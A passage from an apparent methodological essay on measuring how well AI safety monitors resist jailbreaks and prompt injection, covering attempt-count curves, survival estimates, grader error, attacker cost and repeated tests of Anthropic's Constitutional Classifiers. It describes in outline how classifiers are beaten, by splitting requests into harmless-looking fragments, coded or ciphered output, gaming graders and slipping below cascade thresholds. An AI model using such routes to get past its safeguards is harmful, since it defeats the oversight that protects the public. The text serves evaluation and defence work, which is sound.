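The 100% shows that none of these defended systems could withstand everyone who attacked it. It doesn't show how well a typical person would do, because a single success by anyone was enough. Suppose 300 people attack a scenario and each has an independent 1% chance of beating it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

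1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

so a crowd of weak attackers can look very strong when the organiser pools their results.

The search, by contrast, had only one run at each scenario. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, two runs would beat about 90% of the scenarios and three would beat 97%. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but with more runs the search would probably still beat more than 69%.

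The 75% is fairer to compare with one run of the search, but it comes from one person. A gap of two scenarios could easily be due to chance. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, whereas the search was limited to 800 queries on each one. Nasr and colleagues say the comparison would have been better if every participant had been told to make the same number of attempts on each scenario.

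They also report that people were more efficient, with the best participant needing as few as 50 queries. But this figure leaves out the queries of everyone who was slower or failed. If 300 people each made 50 queries, they would have used 15,000 in total. A person may also spend several minutes writing an attempt that a program can generate in seconds. For an operator deciding how to spend a testing budget, the cost or time needed to break each scenario would be more useful than the number of queries.

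### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

A common measure of resistance to jailbreaks is how long an expert needs to find a universal one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the older system to help with biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The newer system took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The attack on the older system worked on 98% of harmful requests, and the attack on the newer one worked on 89%.

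The institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The time experts needed to break a system varied greatly, even among recent ones. For one model, they needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. Models with public weights were also much easier to break. One took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model. Even for the same kind of request, one company's model took at least ten times as long to break as another's. A strong result for biology therefore may not apply to cyberattacks, and one company's result may not apply to another's model.

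The institute found little sign that more capable models were harder to break. It attributes most of the differences to how much effort companies put into building and testing their defences.

Later models show the same pattern. The Decoder reports that in 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 records that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours.

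The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is easier to interpret than a contest's success rate because it relates directly to an attacker's work. But a figure of seven hours may come from one team's single successful search, and another expert might have been quicker or slower. The institute expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack. The figure also measures only the difficulty of finding the first jailbreak, so it stops being a good guide once someone shares one.

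Some testers measure the attacker's cost instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models on the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking them for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. This result is compatible with the institute's finding that it could break every system, because a test with a spending limit can show only that no attack was found within that limit.

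### When automated attackers do better

By mid-2026, an automated attacker had outperformed people in at least one test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a replica of Gray Swan's contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. The 13% appears to be an average success rate for human attacks, so it isn't comparable with the 100% that Nasr and colleagues got by pooling everyone's successes. In the technical paper on the system, also titled *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) caution that people may still find scenarios or types of attack that it wouldn't consider.

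Automated attackers have also caught up with human attackers on some jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which human testers had fully beaten only once in more than 3,700 hours.

Most evaluators can't use GPT-Red, because OpenAI keeps it for internal use. Even OpenAI combines human and automated testing. For GPT-5.6, it used human experts and outside testers as well as more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks.

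With a limited budget, it makes sense to run the automated attack first and pay people to try the scenarios where it fails. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison, the automated attack failed in nine scenarios, and at least one person succeeded in each.

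## Scoring success, false alarms, cost and uncertainty

Attacks by people and by programs both produce a log of tries, flags and replies, which the evaluator has to reduce to a few numbers. A careless choice can make almost any monitor look good or bad. For example, a monitor can catch 99% of attacks by flagging nearly everything, and an attack that works on 1% of tries can still succeed in most cases if the attacker gets hundreds of tries at each.

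### Detection, false alarms and utility

An operator can raise any monitor's detection rate by lowering its threshold, so the rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. To compare two monitors fairly, an evaluator can set both thresholds so that each monitor flags the same tolerable share of ordinary traffic, such as 0.1%, and then run the attacks without changing the thresholds. Measures that average over all thresholds, such as AUROC, are a poor substitute because most of those thresholds would flag far more harmless traffic than anyone could review.

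In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compares two versions of its safeguards for browser agents, using ten injections in each of 389 scenarios. At least one injection worked in one scenario (0.26%) with the older safeguards and in three (0.77%) with the newer ones. But the newer safeguards had a false positive rate 15 times lower on real traffic, and most operators would accept slightly more successful attacks in exchange. The comparison can't show which version is better at recognising injections, because the two ran at different false positive rates.

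A false alarm that withholds one newsletter from an email agent does little harm, but one that blocks a tool call halfway through a job can ruin the whole job. The evaluator therefore also has to report utility, as Nasr and colleagues did for every defence they tested on AgentDojo.

Progent, the defence that restricts an agent's tool calls, looks less attractive once utility is included. In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, the average ASR fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of users' tasks the agent completed also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. Some of the fall in ASR may come from the fall in utility, since an agent that gets less done for its user may also get less done for the attacker. Both utility figures come from runs with an attack present. An evaluator should also measure utility without an attack,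 because those are the conditions ordinary users will experience.

The average ASR includes one group of tasks, out of three, in which the attack never worked, even with no defence. Without that group, the averages would be about 38.7% without a defence and 6.4% with Progent. Progent's improvement is still sixfold, but 4.2% understates the remaining risk for tasks where attacks can work.

### Success over repeated attempts

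A single ASR doesn't show how many tries the attacker had, so an evaluator should plot ASR as a curve against the number of attempts. Anthropic's November 2025 announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, charts prompt-injection success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Willison (2025) transcribed the numbers in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The figures in brackets in the table are the rates we would expect if attempts were independent and each had the model's single-attempt success rate.

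| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% (38%) | 63.0% (99%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% (53%) | 72.4% (>99%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% (58%) | 85.6% (>99%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% (74%) | 87.8% (>99%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% (74%) | 92.0% (>99%) |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the bracketed figures are 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 0.38 and 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99. Unequal difficulty explains why the measured rates are lower. If case i gives way to a share pᵢ of tries, the expected ASR after k tries on each of N cases is

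ASR(k) = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Easy cases break early, and further tries on them don't raise the ASR. Suppose that each try has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the cases and no chance on the other 37%. The ASR would then be 4.7% after one try, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly as in the chart. Other mixtures would fit too. The remaining 37% might be impossible to break or might just need thousands of tries, and only a longer test could distinguish the two.

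Narisetty and colleagues seem to be mistaken in describing the Opus 4.5 figures as the results of an adaptive attack on coding tasks. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts for a different test, the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which Gray Swan built from a fixed pool of attacks that had already worked on several models. The adaptive coding test used Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade. When the model used extended reasoning, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. The 63.0% therefore measures how often an attacker could succeed with a good library of old attacks and no adaptation.

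The rate per try is also easy to confuse with the rate per case. In a browser test in the Opus 4.6 system card, 6.40% of injections worked against Opus 4.5, and the successes were concentrated in 18.77% of the scenarios. Ten independent tries at 6.40% would have broken about 48% of the scenarios. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. That figure is the share of all encountered injections that worked, not the chance that an attacker with 100 attempts gets through. The share of environments in which at least one injection worked could be far higher.

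The number of attempts can change whether a safeguard seems to help. Shade attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model operated a computer without extended reasoning. Adding safeguards lowered Shade's single-attempt success rate from 28.4% to 18.9%, but its success rate over 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The 200-attempt rates in this test are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so the test probably had 14 goals and Shade achieved just one more of them with the safeguards on. The safeguards very likely did no harm, but they gave no visible protection against an attacker with 200 attempts.

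Newer models resist prompt injection much better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 20.0% within 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from a different benchmark with fewer attempts, so subtracting them from the 63.0% would not give a valid measure of improvement.

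### How long cases survive

Evaluators often report the median number of queries before an attack first succeeds. This number is misleading when it leaves out failed attacks, because a better monitor can lower the median by stopping all but the easiest attacks. Suppose an attacker has 800 queries per case. Against monitor A, the attacker succeeds in nine of ten cases, with a median of 100 queries among those successes. Against monitor B, the attacker succeeds in only two of ten, after 15 and 25 queries. The median for B is 20, so B looks five times easier to beat, even though it stopped eight of the ten attacks.

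A survival curve repairs this by showing the share of cases still unbroken after each number of queries. If every search runs to the same limit, the curve is just 100% minus the ASR at each point. Often some searches stop early, because the money runs out or a program crashes. All the evaluator knows about such a case is that breaking it takes more queries than it received. Statisticians call such a case censored, and the standard way to include it is the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

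S(q) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

The product covers every query count up to q at which a case broke. At each of these, dᵢ is the number of cases that broke and nᵢ is the number still under attack just before. Here is the calculation for ten cases:

| Queries | Event | Cases still under attack just before | Share unbroken afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One case breaks | 10 | 90% |
| 50 | One case breaks | 9 | 80% |
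| 100 | Testers abandon two unbroken cases | 8 | 80% |
| 200 | One case breaks | 6 | 67% |
| 400 | One case breaks | 5 | 53% |
| 800 | The budget ends with four unbroken | 4 | 53% |

The median over the four successes is 125 queries. The curve never falls to 50%, so the median over all cases is above 800. The estimated ASR at 800 queries is 47%, while counting the abandoned cases as failures would give 40%.

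This estimate assumes that the testers' reasons for stopping were unrelated to how hard the case was. If the testers abandoned the two cases because they looked hopeless, 47% is too high. Fixing the budget in advance avoids this problem.

The same reasoning applies to hours of expert work. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the testing company Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on the model's cyber safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The right entry for this team is "more than 74 hours". Leaving the team out of an average would make the safeguards look weaker than they are, but its result doesn't prove that no universal jailbreak exists.

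### How much a small test can show

In the test of two retrained models described earlier, an attack hijacked one model in 19 of 40 tasks and the other in 11. To show how far chance could have moved these rates, an evaluator can give a 95% Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. For 19 of 40, p is 0.475 and the interval is 0.477 ± 0.148, or about 33% to 63%. For 11 of 40, it is 0.295 ± 0.134, or about 16% to 43%. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples and extreme rates. If no attack succeeded, it would give an interval of zero width, as if 40 failures had proved that success was impossible.

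The overlap between the two intervals doesn't settle whether the models differ. Both models faced the same 40 tasks, so the evaluator should compare them task by task. If the attack succeeded against both models on 11 tasks and against only the first on eight more, that would be strong evidence of a real difference. If it succeeded against only the first model on 14 tasks and only the second on six, chance could easily explain the gap. Both scenarios give totals of 19 and 11, which is a good reason to publish the result for each task.

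Scenarios have to be the unit of counting, because a hundred attempts at one scenario provide little information about the others. Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.6 system card that extended reasoning raised the model's attack success rate on the ART benchmark from 14.8% to 21.7% at 100 attempts, and that Anthropic could not explain the increase. The benchmark has 19 scenarios, so the increase is equivalent to little more than one scenario and may be due to chance.

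A margin of error can also measure the wrong kind of variation. Narisetty and colleagues give Progent's ASR as 4.2% ± 0.3%, a narrow margin for a small study. The 0.3 is the variation between three runs of the same tasks with the same attack, so it shows that the result is repeatable but doesn't measure how much it would change with different tasks, let alone a better attack.

### When no attack succeeds

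If n independent tries all fail, the highest success rate p still plausible at 95% confidence is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Unless n is small, this is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports zero successes for browser agents across 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, the true success rate could be as high as 3/129, or 2.3%. That is a good result, but the bound covers only scenarios like those in the test and attackers like the one who took part. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whereas an attacker who learns improves with each attempt. A later attacker may also start with a method that nobody in the test had thought of.

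In the computer-use test in the system card for Opus 4.5, an earlier model, Shade never succeeded against the model with extended reasoning, even with 200 attempts. If the test had 14 goals, as the percentages suggest, the 95% upper bound on the success rate was 19%. Anthropic then obtained a stronger version of the attacker from Gray Swan, which succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of cases. Anthropic notes that the stronger attacker was optimised against Claude in a simplified setting and that real success rates would probably be lower. Even so, the original bound did not indicate how often a better attacker could succeed.

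Willison (2026) makes the same point about a challenge in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%, but Willison still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

Zero successes can also come from faulty software. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing language models, reports that correcting errors in how attack programs break text into tokens raised the ASR by up to 28% on some models, with the attack method and model unchanged. This is one more reason to check first that an attack works on an undefended system.

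### The cost of a jailbreak

Operators often want to know how much money an attack costs. The most detailed public attempt to measure this is FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026).

They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. These techniques combine into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. They drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They ran all 1,500 against each model on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

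Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues filtered the combinations in three stages. A jailbreak first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones. They tested the remaining jailbreaks on all 72 requests in the domain and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of each | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Modelled cost of finding the first, by domain |
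|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 | $102 to $206; biology above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 | $307 to $581; biology above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | None found | 0 | Above $14,200 in all five |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | None found | 0 | Above $14,200 in all five |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The two methods ranked the pairs of model and domain in nearly the same order, so the expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search. A random search can therefore show where a system is weak but greatly understate how easily a skilled person could break it.

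The two cost columns answer different questions. The average cost is the total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of those found were variations on the same idea. The modelled cost is an estimate of what an attacker would spend to find the first:

cost ≈ price per try × tries per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

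The attacker in this model tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. The attacker then tests the remaining candidates on 103 requests, enough for an 80% chance of confirming a jailbreak whose true success rate is 85% and at most a 5% chance of accepting one whose rate is 75%. Without the eight-request check, the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in chemistry rises from $102 to $719. The ranking of the models stayed the same under all the settings Timm and colleagues tried, so it is much more reliable than the dollar figures.

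Where the search found no universal jailbreak, they used the rule of three and calculated the cost as if about three of the candidates had worked, which gives the lower bound of $14,200. This bound is the same for every such model and domain, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. Spending $14,200 also wouldn't necessarily produce a jailbreak, because this pool may contain none.

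An attacker with a different method could pay less. Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks. They excluded attacks that revise their attempts after seeing the target's responses, because such searches were too expensive to run across the whole test. They counted only the cost of using the models and assumed that the attacker already had the same tools the researchers used. A real attacker might have to spend weeks building similar tools, or might find a working jailbreak online for free.

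*AdversariaLLM* suggests recording the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of using it. Some methods find a prompt with little effort but need many samples before one works, while others take a long search to find a prompt that then works reliably. The second kind is better for anyone with many requests, or for a group that shares the prompt.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is based on the same test. A model meets it if no known or easily found jailbreak of these kinds reliably gets usable help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues say that failing the standard shows a lack of state-of-the-art security but passing does not show that a model is secure, which is the right way to interpret results from static attacks.

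Their baseline data also provide some evidence about monitors. When they sent the harmful requests with no jailbreak, Google's service blocked 97% to 100% of the biology requests before the model produced anything, but almost none in the other domains. Biology was also the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak for Gemini. Grok showed a similar though less sharp pattern. A filter outside the model may well explain these results, but GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in explosives with few such blocks, so there are other ways to achieve this.

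### Errors in grading

All of these counts depend on a grader deciding which answers were successes. Timm and colleagues had three automated graders score each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and counted a success only if all three scores were high enough. They then compared the verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. Where the verdict and the label disagreed, people labelled the answer again without seeing either one, which changed 18 of the 84 disputed labels. Measured against the corrected labels, the automated graders counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes.

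If f is the first error rate and m is the second, then

measured ASR = true ASR × (1 − m) + (1 − true ASR) × f

With these error rates, the measured ASR would be 3.0% when the true ASR is 1%, and 61.6% when the true ASR is 80%. The grader would make a strong monitor seem to let through three times as many attacks as it does, and make a weak monitor look better than it is.

False successes also build up over repeated attempts. If 2.3% of failures independently count as successes, 100 attempts on a case that nobody can break will produce at least one false success about 90% of the time. This may have helped inflate scores on the ART benchmark. Anthropic and Gray Swan later corrected grading errors in it, and the Opus 4.6 system card puts Opus 4.5 at 16.5% after 100 attempts instead of 63.0%. The grading errors may explain only some of the drop, because the newer figure covers only indirect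 injections and the original chart may have included direct attacks too. The 63.0% is out of date as a score for that model, but the chart still illustrates why the number of attempts matters.

Missed successes matter most where a result depends on a cut-off. In biology, FAR.AI's graders missed a third of the real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Grading may therefore partly explain the lack of universal biology jailbreaks, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Clear answers from a strong jailbreak may also be easier to grade than the average success.

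The miss rate also depends on which answers people checked. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini, Timm and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of graded successes and graded failures. By their figures, 58 of the 206 graded failures (28%) were real successes. In a full run, where failures may greatly outnumber successes, the graders could miss a much larger share of the successes than 23.6%. The 200 answers checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real successes, so the graders' miss rate on well-defended models is unknown.

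Some evaluators check only one kind of error. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, had three models vote again on every apparent success. This removes false successes but can't recover missed ones, so it can only lower the ASR. Anthropic accepted the opposite bias in its first browser test, where the grader sometimes reported false successes but missed almost no real ones. That is safer for a developer who wants to avoid overstating a system's security. In the later version, a program inside the test environment checked whether each injection had worked. This is better still when the attacker's goal is a specific action.

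Jailbreaks rarely allow such a simple check, because someone has to judge whether the answer is useful. *AdversariaLLM* includes 13 graders from earlier research and notes that scores from prompted models are hard to compare across papers because the papers use different instructions and models. An evaluator should therefore name the exact grader and have people label a random sample of both the successes and the failures it reports. For an ASR over many attempts, it is also worth checking by hand at least one success in every case the grader calls broken.

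### What a jailbroken answer is worth

Even an accurate grader may count a muddled answer as a full success. An attack that evades the monitor but also confuses the model is less useful to the attacker, so it should get a lower score.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured this loss in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice science questions, tried ten ways of asking each question, and kept the best result for each jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. More capable models were better at decoding the ciphers that many of the jailbreaks used.

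The loss was larger on questions that need reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a set of biology questions that mostly test recall. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. A jailbreak that barely affects a model's answers to factual questions may therefore still make the model much worse at long tasks.

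Multiple-choice scores also understate the loss, because guessing alone gets some answers right. Cunningham and colleagues measured a drop from 74.2% to 49%. That drop is 34% of the original score, but about 51% of the part above the 25% expected from guessing.

An evaluator can account for the model's lost accuracy by multiplying the share of requests that get past the monitor by the share of accuracy the model keeps. Some of the ciphers Zhu and colleagues tested got as many as 92% of harmful requests past Anthropic's classifier, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy, which gives a score of about 0.61. The automated attack Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 92% to 100% past the classifier and reduced accuracy by less than 5%, for a score of at least 0.87. The evaluator should publish both parts of the score and judge the monitor by the best attack instead of the average.

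Boundary Point Jailbreaking also found that the attack versions that best evaded the classifier degraded the model's answers no more than the others did, so a developer can't count on this capability loss for protection. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it when arguing that a model is safe.

Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks covers more than the quality of the answer, including how much a jailbreak adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. Such judgements mattered in the Trajectory Labs test of Fable 5.1, where the testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted work and that the other ten came from splitting a task into harmless-looking requests. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, and in each case a weaker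 model supplied the critical steps.

Counting only the exploits that Fable 5.1 produced alone would give zero, while counting those it contributed to would give four. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do as well unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. This is an assumption by the company whose product was being tested. An evaluator could check it by giving a less capable model the same four tasks and the same amount of human help, without access to Fable 5.1.

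## One monitor tested repeatedly: Constitutional Classifiers

Since early 2025, Anthropic has published several tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, a family of monitors that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tests used different people, questions, prizes and graders, so comparing their results takes care.

Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model with no refusal training writes example requests and answers for each kind. The developers make more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known jailbreaks, then train the classifiers on the results.

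### The 2025 prototype

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, fine-tuned two classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard that model. One checked the request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. The researchers invited 405 people to attack the system and told them how it was built. They counted 183 of these people as active, meaning each had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked at least three of them.

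Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report for finding a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. To grade answers, the researchers collected responses from a model without safeguards and listed the specific points these usually contained. A language model then checked how many of those points a participant's answer covered. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average response from the model without safeguards.

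None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five. They estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000 hours".

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, making it unusable in a product. The test showed that a monitor can resist skilled attackers for a long time if its builders accept many false alarms, but it couldn't show that a usable monitor would do the same. Even for the prototype, by the rule of three, up to 1.6% of similar participants (about one in 60) might have found a universal jailbreak.

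The grading had errors in both directions. Many of the best reports had exploited the grader rather than getting past the classifiers, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing answers long enough to cover the listed points. In the other direction, participants earned their money once an answer was half as detailed as one from an unguarded model, so they had little reason to improve an attack further.

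One report seemed to show a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it, which is fair in a test of the classifier. It should count in a test of the defended system, though, because a real attacker would have kept the answers.

The researchers also trained a version that uses less compute and follows a different constitution, limited to chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. Anthropic reports that it cut the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Some of these prompts were designed to get around classifiers, but nobody revised them in response to this version, so the test was static.

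### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two.

Anthropic judged that one of the four participants had found a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because that participant had to feed in parts of an answer and rework the method for some questions. The other two didn't meet its criteria. An evaluator could therefore correctly report one, two or four breaks from the same week, depending on the definition used.

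Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) shows that the 339 participants were only those who got past the first question, so more people than that tried. It estimates that the four who finished each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50. Together they account for roughly 200 of the 3,700 hours, while everyone else averaged about ten. Treating 3,700 hours as the time needed for a jailbreak would therefore overstate it more than seventyfold.

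Fifty hours is still hard to translate into the effort a real attacker would need. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, and those who got through the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback. Someone trying to make a weapon would instead have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally have investigated users who kept triggering them and tried to fix the weaknesses those users found. The grader did make the task slightly harder by refusing to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question, but most participants just ran it again.

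The demonstration showed that this version had a universal jailbreak. It is less clear how the result applies to Anthropic's products. The company warned that the classifiers it was about to deploy might be easier to beat because they were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

### Judging the whole exchange

Further testing exposed the two weaknesses described earlier: attackers could break a request into harmless-looking fragments or have the model write its answer in code. Both attacks rely on one classifier seeing only the request and the other seeing only the answer.

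Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the output together with the input. Fragments in the input often become recognisable once the model starts putting them together, and coded output is easier to recognise when the classifier also has the instructions for the code.

Paid testers attacked this design and the old one to compare them, and later did the same with two designs that use less computing power. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The table shows how much computing power each design uses, with the old design set at 100.

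| System | Model it guarded | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | Traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
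| Production system, January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the old design, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it is substantially more robust. But 13 and 2 are small numbers. Suppose the two designs were equally easy to break. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The chance that two or fewer did is

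0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

Chance alone would therefore produce a gap this large in the new design's favour about one time in four. The 95% interval for the exchange classifier's true rate runs from a twentieth of the old design's rate to twice that rate. The calculation assumes that vulnerabilities are found independently, so the evidence is weaker still if one person found several of the 13.

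Together, the three newer systems had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. This makes it more likely that judging whole exchanges helps, but the comparison pools contests with different rules, and I know of no reason to have chosen it before seeing the results.

The classifiers also guarded different models, the old ones Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the new one Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because the classifiers provide most of the protection. The earlier study supports this view. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their contest, refusal training cut the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Still, an attack succeeds only if the model can answer the disguised request,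 and a more capable model is better at this, which would have made the exchange classifier's test harder.

The query count also depends partly on the classifier being tested. To exclude people using the free access for other purposes, Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. A classifier that refuses more brings more users into the count, which lowers its rate of vulnerabilities per query. The effect may be slight, but it would be safer to decide who counts as an attacker without using the monitor's refusals.

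### A cheaper system, and the experts outside the bounty

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a classifier three times its size. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because its flags only trigger a check by the larger one. With newer models and some engineering improvements, the cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

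This design is risky because an attack that gets past the small classifier never reaches the large one. The researchers set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal testing. That is a sensible method, but it doesn't show how well the small classifier would catch attacks designed to score below the threshold.

Human testers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the exchange classifier's rate. But the researchers had since replaced four of the contest's eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, shifted more of the money towards universal jailbreaks, and given participants practice questions with the grading rubrics. Better-equipped testers should find more vulnerabilities, so the similar rates could hide an improvement in the monitor, or a decline if the new questions were harder to get answered.

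No bounty participant found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

I think this footnote is the most useful result in the paper for anyone who commissions such tests. The contest was large, well paid and better designed than most, but it still missed attacks that existed at the time.

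The footnote doesn't name the experts or describe the resources they had. Anthropic gives some outside testers much more help than bounty participants get. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that US and UK government testers received the classifiers' scores directly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a UK government tester describes finding several attacks on Constitutional Classifiers and working with Anthropic to fix them.

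### Probes and the production system

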